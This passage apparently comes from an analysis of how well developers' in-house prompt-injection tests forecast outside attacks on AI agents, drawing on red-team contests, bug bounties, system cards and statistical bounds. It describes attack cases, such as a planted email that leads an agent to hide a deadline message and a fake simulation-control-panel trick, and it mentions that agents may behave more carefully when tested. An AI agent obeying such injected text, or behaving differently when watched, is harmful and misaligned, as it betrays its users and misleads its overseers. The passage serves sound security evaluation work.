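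That check is possible because software makers don't control the record of attacks on their products. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report at least one of the 495 newly exploited flaws. For agents, the developer usually holds both the test results and the logs from use. A rule that required developers to publish the number of tasks, detected attacks and confirmed hijackings would make it much harder for them to use a flattering test to hide how often their agents are hijacked. The rule would also need to set a standard for how developers look for hijackings, because otherwise the developer that looked least carefully would report the fewest.

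## In-house and outside attackers tested on the same systems

Developers do not publish how often their agents are hijacked in use, so the best public check on an in-house attack success rate is a contest in which outsiders attack the same agents for prizes. Contestants choose their own methods and may know tricks the in-house attacker never tries.

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts the outcome it is used to forecast. In-house rates can forecast the level of outside rates, the ranking of several agents, or both. The forecast of the level is good if an agent's in-house rate divided by its outside rate, the rate at which outsiders succeed against it, is close to 1. It is still useful if that ratio is about the same for every agent, because a buyer can then correct for it. The measure for ranking is the share of agent pairs in which the agent with the lower in-house rate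 also has the lower outside rate. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

Suppose three agents have in-house attack success rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, and outsiders later succeed against them 0.1%, 0.2% and 8% of the time. The in-house rates rank all three agents correctly, so a buyer who picks the agent with the lowest rate chooses well. But the in-house rate is ten times the outside rate for the first two agents and only half the outside rate for the third. A buyer who used it to decide whether the third agent was safe enough to be given access to a mailbox would underestimate the risk.

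### The March 2026 contest

The most detailed public record of outsiders attacking agents comes from a three-week contest on Gray Swan's website, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Eighteen scenarios used agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, 15 used coding agents, and 8 used agents that operate a graphical interface. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker has to use a planted marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

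Contestants saw the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could read the agent's response before revising their text. Random aliases hid the models' names, so nobody could choose a target by its reputation. Contestants could practise as often as they liked and asked for a verdict only when they thought an attack had worked. The published success rates are confirmed successes divided by all attempts, including practice. The rate across all models was about 3.2%, but 12.8% of the attacks submitted for a verdict succeeded.

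Excluding four pilot scenarios, attack success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the remaining 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability did not predict these results well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

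The rule that an agent must hide the attack for it to count as successful widened the gap between the best and worst models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply met them in 24% of the cases where it carried out the harmful action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. The difference between the two models is therefore eightfold when only the harmful action counts, compared with 17-fold when all the criteria apply.

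Each model's total of successful attacks rose at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, rather than levelling off as it would have if contestants had been running out of weaknesses. At Opus 4.5's rate, another thousand attempts by the same people would have produced about five more successes. But the steady rate does not mean that they kept finding new kinds of attack, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One contestant succeeded 63 times, across 21 scenarios and nine models, with closely similar attacks telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel.

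Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. Testing with attacks collected from weak models therefore makes strong models look safer than they are. The replayed set has this bias too, since 344 of its attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5.

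The replay kept most of the contest's ranking but changed the order among the weaker models. In the contest, attacks succeeded most often by far against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the replayed attacks worked more often on Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than on Gemini (45%). Two tests based on the same contestants' work can therefore give different answers about which of several weak agents is weakest.

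### Are the contest's rates an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks occur. This is reasonable because real attackers rarely see the victim's conversation or know which tools the agent has, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models.

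However, the average success rate of a mixed group of contestants cannot be an upper bound on the success rate of the best ones. Suppose novices make 90% of the attempts and succeed 0.1% of the time, while experts make the other 10% and succeed 4.1% of the time. The overall rate is 0.5%, the same as for Opus 4.5, but anyone an expert targets faces a rate about eight times as high. The real mix is unknown. About 50 people accounted for some 88% of the contest's activity, so the published rates depend heavily on their skill and habits.

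Practice attempts also lower the average success rate. An expert who writes 40 failed drafts before finding a text that works every time has a success rate of 2.4% in the contest, but can then send that text to a thousand victims. The contest rates are therefore more plausible as an upper bound for an attacker of average skill than for a patient expert. For the expert, the more relevant figure is the share of scenarios that somebody broke, which was 35% for Opus 4.5.

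### Claude Opus 4.5 against different attackers

Claude Opus 4.5 is the best single case for comparing in-house and outside results because several groups of attackers tested it. The table shows results from the contest, the benchmark results The Decoder reported, the browser test Anthropic published in November 2025, and results from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. None of the tests used the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Where a test has results both with and without extended thinking, the table gives the one without, because the contest switched it off for Opus 4.5.

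| Test of Opus 4.5 | Source of the attacks | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 contest | People, revising as they went | 0.5% | 35.1%, about 320 attempts each |
| Gray Swan's older benchmark | Replayed attacks from a 2025 contest | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 attempts |
| The same, indirect attacks only | Replayed attacks from a 2025 contest | – | 16.5% after 100 attempts |
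| Browser, November 2025 | Program combining known techniques | 8.0% | Not published |
| Browser, February 2026 | Program combining known techniques | 5.06% | 16.2% after 10 attempts |
| Coding, February 2026 | Shade | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 attempts |
| Graphical interface, original attacker | Shade | 0.71% | 28.6% after 200 attempts |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | Shade | 35.4% | 85.7% after 200 attempts |

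The success rates per attempt differ by a factor of about 70 for the same model. Much of the difference comes from how the testers selected the attacks. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on several models, whereas the contest's average includes all failed attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed only successful attacks from their contest, Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The benchmark's 63.0% also seems to include attacks by users, which the contest did not allow. Only the contest usually required concealment.

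The results are closer together when measured by the share of scenarios that attackers broke, which was between 16% and 35% in five of the tests. Some of this agreement is luck, because the number of attempts per scenario ranged from 10 to about 320. Ten attempts per scenario in the browser broke almost as large a share as 200 per scenario on the coding agent.

On the graphical interface, contestants succeeded in 1.1% of attempts, close to the original attacker's 0.71%. The stronger attacker's rate was 35.4%, about 32 times the contestants' rate. The stronger attacker was better at finding weaknesses, but its rate predicted the contestants' rate much less accurately than the original attacker's did.

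The ranking held up better. Contestants succeeded twice as often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 as against Opus 4.5, and four of the five in-house tests put the two models in the same order:

| Success per attempt | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet's rate ÷ Opus's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 contest | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2 |
| Browser, November 2025 | 8.0% | 13.8% | 1.7 |
| Browser, February 2026 | 5.06% | 16.23% | 3.2 |
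| Coding, February 2026 | 0.7% | 31.6% | 45 |
| Graphical interface, original attacker | 0.71% | 28.4% | 40 |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | 35.4% | 19.0% | 0.5 |

The coding test ranked the two models in the same order as the contest, but it showed a 45-fold difference between them, whereas contestants found a twofold difference across all surfaces. On the graphical interface, the stronger attacker's results ranked the models in the opposite order from the contest when extended thinking was off. Turning it on reversed that ranking, with attacks succeeding less often against Opus 4.5 (28.0%) than against Sonnet 4.5 (41.8%).

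### The live bug bounty

A closer comparison appears in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty in which expert red-teamers attacked Sonnet 5 and other models for prizes. They did not know which model they were attacking. The bounty used 11 new scenarios, four each for coding and other tools and three for graphical interfaces, and the Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products. The same system card has results from Shade and from the browser test:

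| Test | Safeguards | Unit | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, all surfaces | Off | Attempts | 0.19% | 0.19% | 1.41% |
| Bounty, coding | Off | Attempts | 0.1% | 0.41% | 3.3% |
| Bounty, graphical interface | Off | Attempts | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.45% |
| Bounty, other tools | Off | Attempts | 0.35% | 0% | 0.83% |
| Shade, coding | Off | Attempts | 0.31% | 7.03% | 12.71% |
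| Shade, coding | Off | Scenarios | 7 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Shade, coding | On | Attempts | 0.09% | 2.09% | 2.99% |
| Shade, graphical interface | Off | Attempts | 2.25% | 7.14% | 12.0% |
| Shade, graphical interface | Off | Scenarios | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Shade, graphical interface | On | Attempts | 1.46% | 5.11% | 6.21% |
| Browser | Off | Attempts | 0.93% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
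| Browser | Off | Scenarios | 9 of 129 | 81 of 129 | 98 of 129 |
| Browser | On | Attempts | 0% | 0.08% | 1.16% |

Thinking was on in all of these tests. The browser rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards is lower than the 0.5% that Anthropic published in May, because the June test used newer safeguards.

Shade and the bounty had two surfaces in common, coding and the graphical interface. For coding, Shade's success rates per attempt without safeguards put all three pairs of models in the same order as the red-teamers' results. On the graphical interface, the order matched for two pairs, and the red-teamers' results for the third were tied.

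For coding, Shade's attack success rate was about 3 times the bounty's for Sonnet 5, 17 times for Opus 4.8 and 4 times for Sonnet 4.6. On the graphical interface, it was about 32, 102 and 27 times the bounty's for the same three models, respectively. Dividing Shade's rates by a constant would therefore not have predicted the bounty's.

Shade's results also misplaced Opus 4.8 relative to the other two models. In the coding test, Shade's success rate against Opus 4.8 was 23 times its rate against Sonnet 5 and a little over half its rate against Sonnet 4.6, so Opus 4.8 looked much more like the older Sonnet 4.6. Red-teamers, however, succeeded equally often against Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 across all surfaces, and more than seven times as often against Sonnet 4.6. Shade had also trained against Sonnet 4.6 for the coding test, which should have widened the gap between that model and Opus 4.8.

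Part of the difference in success rates comes from the bounty's rules, which allowed each red-teamer only one successful attack per scenario and model. A red-teamer who first succeeds on the 50th attempt has to stop there, for a rate of 2%. An automated attacker with 200 attempts that also first succeeds on the 50th could keep using the text that worked. If half of its remaining attempts succeeded, it would finish with 76 successes in 200 attempts, or 38%, even though it found the same weakness no faster than the person did.

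This rule does not explain why Shade's rate was far too high for Opus 4.8 in particular. Shade had learned its coding attacks on earlier Claude models, and these may transfer better to some new models than to others, whereas the red-teamers could adapt to each model separately. People also developed the browser attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8, so poor transfer could partly explain Sonnet 5's much lower rate.

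Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts in the bounty, so small differences are hard to interpret. A rate of 0.07% is one success in about 1,400 attempts, so the tie on the graphical interface could come from a single success against each model. The gap between these two models and Sonnet 4.6 is much less likely to be due to chance.

A fixed set of human attacks came closer than Shade to predicting the tie between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, even though it could not adapt to the models. Gray Swan had held another contest with 28 new scenarios and selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well. Anthropic later reported that, within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. This benchmark was probably the better predictor because its attacks came from the same kind of people as the bounty's, working on the same company's platform. A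 sample of a group's earlier attacks may be more useful for forecasting what that group will do than a stronger attacker of a different kind.

### Later models

The system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has no bounty result because Anthropic was still setting up the bounty. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists no live bounty. For these models, the closest available evidence to an outside result comes from the fixed attacks from Gray Swan's contests. It is weaker than evidence from live attackers because nobody revised the attacks for the model being tested.

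The July card gives both kinds of result for four models. The first column below is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts using attacks from the contest, and the others are shares of attempts:

| With thinking, no extra safeguards | Contest attacks | Shade, coding | Shade, graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
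| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

The four models form six pairs. The graphical-interface test ranked five of these pairs in the same order as the contest attacks did, the browser test three and the coding test two. Guessing would match three on average. Several of the misordered pairs were nearly tied on one of the tests, and the contest attacks cover every surface except the browser, so the disagreement is less serious than these counts suggest. Even so, Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in both the coding and browser tests but the highest against the contest attacks, so a buyer who relied on either test would have chosen the model that did worst against outside attackers.

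The bounty could have helped settle which result was right for Mythos 5, but Gray Swan could not include that model because Anthropic had withdrawn it in response to a US government export control directive.

The September card shows another reversal. Anthropic reports that contest attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. In Shade's coding test, however, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. Both results partly reflect a third model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic reroutes requests to it when a classifier suspects they are dangerous. This happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs in the contest test.

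Rerouting, which the July test did not include, may also help explain why Opus 5's rate in Shade's coding test rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, and why the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27 out of 40. If so, a change meant to make the test more like the product contributed to an almost fivefold increase, which is as large as many of the differences that buyers might use to choose between models.

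The contest attacks are also an outside check on OpenAI's training with GPT-Red. OpenAI had found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, and that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack replayed from the 2025 contest. For attacks from the newer contest, Anthropic reports a success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, of 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so by this measure the extra training made almost no difference to how often newer human attacks succeeded.

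One reason for caution is that Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and another is that it is unclear which safeguards were active when the testers used OpenAI's public service. GPT-5.5 had itself been trained on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison does not measure the whole benefit of that training. Still, resisting all the 2025 attacks did not predict resisting all the attacks in the next contest.

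Fixed attacks can also be biased against particular models. In the September card, Anthropic notes that models the contestants attacked usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because the contestants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting benchmark results for those models. The same bias can affect in-house tests, where a model the attacker trained against may look less safe than a newer one it did not train against.

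### Attacks on released browser agents

Outsiders have also successfully attacked released products, including the agent in OpenAI's Atlas in October 2025, the month Atlas launched. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge a user's click in Claude for Chrome and make the agent read private email. These attacks are more realistic than a contest in one respect, because they target the product people use, with its safeguards and bugs.

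Published demonstrations of successful attacks provide little evidence about whether an in-house rate is accurate, because they don't include the number of attempts. Suppose an attack on a browser agent succeeds 0.08% of the time, the rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. A researcher who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 55% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9992^1000). Both a published success and a failure to find one would therefore be consistent with the low rate.

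A reliable attack would be stronger evidence. If a researcher found a text that worked nine times out of ten on the same product, the developer's test must have missed or underweighted an important weakness. Even then, 0.08% might be the correct average over the attacks in the test. But the discovery would change the mix of attacks in use, since other people could copy the text.

The outside attacks on these two products can't be compared directly with in-house success rates. The forged click in Claude for Chrome exploited an ordinary software bug, which injection tests don't measure, and OpenAI did not publish a success rate for its automated attacks on Atlas.

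### When a ranking can be trusted

On this evidence, in-house attackers predict how models rank better than they predict attack success rates. Shade ranked all five untied pairs of models in the bounty correctly but overestimated the success rates by factors of 3 to 102. The rankings are sometimes wrong too, especially for models with similar rates, and a simple calculation shows why errors in the rates and errors in the rankings are connected.

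Let *f* = *a* ÷ *b* be the factor by which an in-house test overestimates an agent's outside rate. For two agents,

*b*₁ ÷ *b*₂ = (*a*₁ ÷ *a*₂) × (*f*₂ ÷ *f*₁).

If the test overestimated both agents' attack success rates by the same factor, however large, the last term would be 1 and the ranking would be right. The ranking can be wrong only when the test overestimates one agent's rate by a larger factor than the other's. If one factor is never more than *F* times the other, the ranking is right whenever one agent's in-house rate is more than *F* times the other's.

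In the bounty, *F* was about 5.5 for coding (17 ÷ 3.1) and 3.8 for the graphical interface (102 ÷ 27). Models could therefore have been ranked safely from Shade's results if the gap between them was more than about sixfold, but not if it was only twofold. This fits the reversals between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on the graphical interface, where the in-house gap was 1.9-fold, and between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in coding, where it was 3.5-fold. Three models from one developer are too few to establish a general threshold. *F* is probably larger for models from different developers, particularly if one of them trained its model against the attacker used in the test.

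The threshold also applies only within one surface, such as browsing or coding. Browser attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, but Mythos 5 did better against contest attacks on coding, graphical interfaces and other tools. A company that wants a browser agent should compare browser results, preferably from an attacker that had the same chance to adapt to each model.

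A buyer cannot tell from a ranking, even a correct one, whether the best agent is safe enough. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 shared first place in the bounty, and red-teamers still succeeded once in about 530 attempts against each. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many attacks the agent will face and how much harm a successful one would do, neither of which a ranking or contest can measure.

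## What a success rate near zero can establish

In Anthropic's July 2026 browser test, none of the red-teamers' 1,290 attempts (ten at each of 129 scenarios) succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with safeguards on. The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection for browser agents. According to Anthropic, the agent ran in Claude Cowork with auto mode on, which is the company's strongest set of safeguards. In auto mode, an attack has to get past two defenses. Probes flag text in the tools' output that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

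Auto mode is probably the main reason for the zero result. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking on, and 15 with it off. Auto mode also cut the number of broken scenarios from 71 to zero for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8.

Many users did not have auto mode on in July. It became the default in Claude Code on 14 August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in most other Claude apps only in late October. Cowork users without auto mode still had the probes, but Anthropic did not publish a browser result for the probes alone.

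### The highest rate compatible with zero successes

Suppose the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which attackers will target the agent. Let *p* be the share of those situations in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. The chance that no attack succeeds in any of the 129 scenarios is then (1 − *p*)^129. If *p* were 1%, this chance would be 27%, so seeing no successes would not be very surprising. If *p* were 5%, it would be about 0.1%.

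The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result has a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^129 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

The rule of three approximates the limit after *n* clean trials as 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that developers could publish such a limit with every clean result at no extra cost.

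Using all 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 scenarios would give a limit of 0.23%, but only if the attempts were independent. Anthropic's results without safeguards suggest they were not. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, all in 11 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the same success rate would have produced successes in about 40 scenarios.

A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The 48 successes in 11 scenarios imply a correlation of at least about 0.36. If the attempts against auto mode were equally correlated, 1,290 of them would be equivalent to about 300 independent ones, and the limit would be about 1%.

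### Why the limit does not carry over to use

Anthropic selected environments in which the agent was certain to see the injection, and it chose the people who supplied the attacks, so the 129 scenarios are not a random sample of future attacks. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive, but the results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical to those it published in May, so it probably reused the May attacks. Red-teamers had developed those against the older Opus 4.7. If Anthropic did reuse them, none had been adapted to Opus 5 or to auto mode, whereas a future attacker can adapt attacks to both.

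Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix of attacks puts no limit on the success rate for another mix, unless something links the two. If a kind of attack always works but makes up only one in 10,000 of the attacks that the testers might have chosen, 129 scenarios will almost certainly miss it. That same kind could still make up most of the attacks in use.

Knowing how far the two mixes overlap would restore a limit. Suppose a share *c* of the attacks in use resemble a random draw from the tester's source, and nothing is known about the rest. The field success rate could then be as high as

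*c* × 2.3% + (1 − *c*) × 100%.

This is 3.3% if *c* is 99%, and about 12% if *c* is 90%. Developers would need a large sample of real attacks to estimate *c*, and Kaur knows of no such public collection. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

An attack from outside the sample can turn up quickly, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which another company, Trajectory Labs, used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models in auto mode. The same calculation as before gives an upper limit of 4.1% of scenarios. Constantin (2026) then reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had hijacked Opus 5 in auto mode in up to 80% of attempts.

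The two results are compatible because the 4.1% applies to scenarios like those in the test, and Rehberger's attack evidently differed from those. His attack was on the coding agent, so it does not disprove the browser result either. It shows that an agent can get a clean result from an independent tester, on scenarios the developer had never seen, and still be vulnerable to an attack that usually works.

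### How far a clean result should move belief

A buyer usually starts with some opinion about an agent, so Kaur asks how much a clean result should change the odds between two specific success rates, one higher than the other. The answer is the likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio near zero almost rules out the higher rate.

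Kaur's main example has 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean result has a 59.4% chance at the higher rate and a 77.1% chance at the lower one, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%. The table adds a pair of higher rates and applies the same formula to 129 scenarios, treating them as independent:

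| Trials | Rates to tell apart | Chance of a clean result at each | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% and 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 520 | 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% and 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 129 | 2% and 1% | 7.4% and 27.3% | 0.27 | 21% |
| 129 | 0.2% and 0.1% | 77.2% and 87.9% | 0.88 | 47% |

The browser result is therefore fairly good evidence against a rate of 2% on attacks like those in the test, but it is almost no help in telling a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. Kaur objects to calling safety benchmarks nearly worthless, because a modest test works well when failures are common enough that it would probably find some.

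The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate. A test with no successful attacks needs 458 trials to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5% with a likelihood ratio of 0.1. It needs 4,602 trials to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 46,049 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. How small the ratio should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01, which roughly doubles the number of trials in each case.

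A single failure can shift the odds between two possible rates more than a clean result does. In 520 trials, one failure multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, however, one failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average and the lower one between two and three.

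### Attacks that separate weak agents from strong ones

A developer can get much more evidence from each trial by using a better attacker, but "better" here does not simply mean one that succeeds more often. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the attacker succeeds against a weak agent and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against a strong one. After *n* independent failures, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

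Suppose the attacker breaks 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones. A failed attack is then one ninth as likely if the agent is weak as if it is strong (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the agent is weak. Someone who began at even odds should now think there is a 10% chance that the agent is weak. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 trials without a successful attack to get equally strong evidence that the success rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

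Now suppose the attacker breaks 90% of weak agents and 85% of strong ones. One failure gives 0.58 bits of evidence, and five give 2.92, less than a single failure by the first attacker. If it breaks 90% of both, a failure is no evidence, because it is just as likely with a strong agent as with a weak one. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show why a developer should publish how its attacker does against agents known to be weak and agents known to be strong, along with its result on the new agent.

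Anthropic's browser test provides part of this information. The same attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but in only five with the safeguards of May 2026 and one with auto mode. The attacks are much more useful for distinguishing a protected agent from an unprotected one than for distinguishing good safeguards from slightly worse ones. A test of auto mode would be more convincing if the attackers had first beaten a deliberately weakened version of it most of the time.

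The 3.17 bits also depend on what counts as a trial. If an expert sends an agent 100 texts, revising each after seeing the last one fail, the whole campaign is one trial in Kaur's analysis, because the 100 attempts are not independent. A second trial would need another expert, or a new run of the automated attacker that carries over no information from the first. Counting every attempt as a trial would overstate the strength of the evidence by a factor of up to 100.

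Even separate runs can share a weakness. If five copies of one automated attacker all lack the same attack technique, their five failures provide little more evidence than one. An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in use, which would make every run less informative.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The methods so far treat every failed attack alike, but some come much closer to success than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to estimate how bad the worst input in a large deployment will be, even if no input in the test caused a failure. The team, mostly from Anthropic, borrowed the idea from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For an agent, an input would be an injection in a particular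 scenario, and the method would work like this:

1. Draw a test set, say 1,000 inputs, from the same source as the inputs expected in use.
2. Estimate for each input the probability *p* that it causes the unwanted behaviour, for example by running it many times.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate *S*, the share of inputs that score at least as high.
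5. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a* × score + *b*. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top of many distributions.
6. Extend the line to *S* = 1 ÷ *n* to forecast the highest score among *n* inputs, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose one input in 100 causes a failure at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 does so at least 1% of the time. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast failure rate for the worst input is then 4.6% among 10,000 inputs, 13% among 100,000 and about 26% among a million. A developer who had tested only 1,000 inputs would learn that a million inputs probably include one that causes a failure about a quarter of the time.

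Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed the true highest probability by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method underestimated the danger 72% of the time, and the extreme-value method did so 34% of the time. Larger test sets helped. When the team used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

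Step 2 is expensive, because an event with a probability of one in 10,000 may not appear even once in 10,000 runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with a method called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers more likely, collect answers from the copy, and weight each one by

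probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered copy.

The weights correct for the alteration, so the average still estimates the original model's risk. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has and an outside tester usually lacks.

The same team found that small changes in wording can greatly affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. It had a language model rephrase such requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer that tests one wording of an injection may therefore learn little about how often other wordings would succeed.

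### When the mix of attacks changes

These forecasts estimate what would happen with more inputs of the same kinds as those tested. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment inputs from the same source, and acknowledge that real adversaries may change their requests in response to the model. Scores for a new kind of attack may fall far from the line fitted to the old kinds.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how this error arises even when the source of the attacks doesn't change. In one experiment, users try to make a model reveal a password. A strong kind of attack makes up 0.32% of the attempts, so a test set of 44 usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 contains about three. The line then describes only the weaker attacks, so the forecast is too low. On real user messages marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest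 chance of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were less accurate when they drew the test set only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment set from the others. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. They also prove that two mixes of inputs can be almost identical by common measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

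A better way of fitting the line wouldn't solve this, because scores for common inputs may carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model until its worst failures follow the line, which made the squared forecast error 14 to 60 times smaller in their main experiments. The method also worked when the mix of inputs differed between testing and deployment, but only because the researchers could train on samples of the deployment mix. A developer can't collect samples of attacks that nobody has invented yet. None of these three papers tested its forecasts on injections hidden in emails or web pages, so it is unknown how accurate the forecasts would be for hijacked agents.

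### A very low rate across millions of attacks

Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It gives one harmful answer a day on average. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

Multiplying the number of attacks by the success rate shows how much a clean test of 129 scenarios leaves open:

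| Success rate per attack | Successes in 1 million attacks | Successes in 100 million attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 100 |

All three rates would be compatible with the browser result even if the scenarios had been a random sample. Lowering the upper limit to 0.0001% would take about three million independent trials without a successful attack.

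These are numbers of attacks, not tasks. At the rate found in the web crawl, agents reading a billion random pages would encounter only about 8,000 injections, and at a success rate of 0.01%, about one would succeed.

These totals also assume that attackers keep sending the same mix of texts. An average success rate of one in a million could mean that one text in a million always works and the rest never do. An attacker who finds that text could then hijack every agent that reads it until the developer blocks it.
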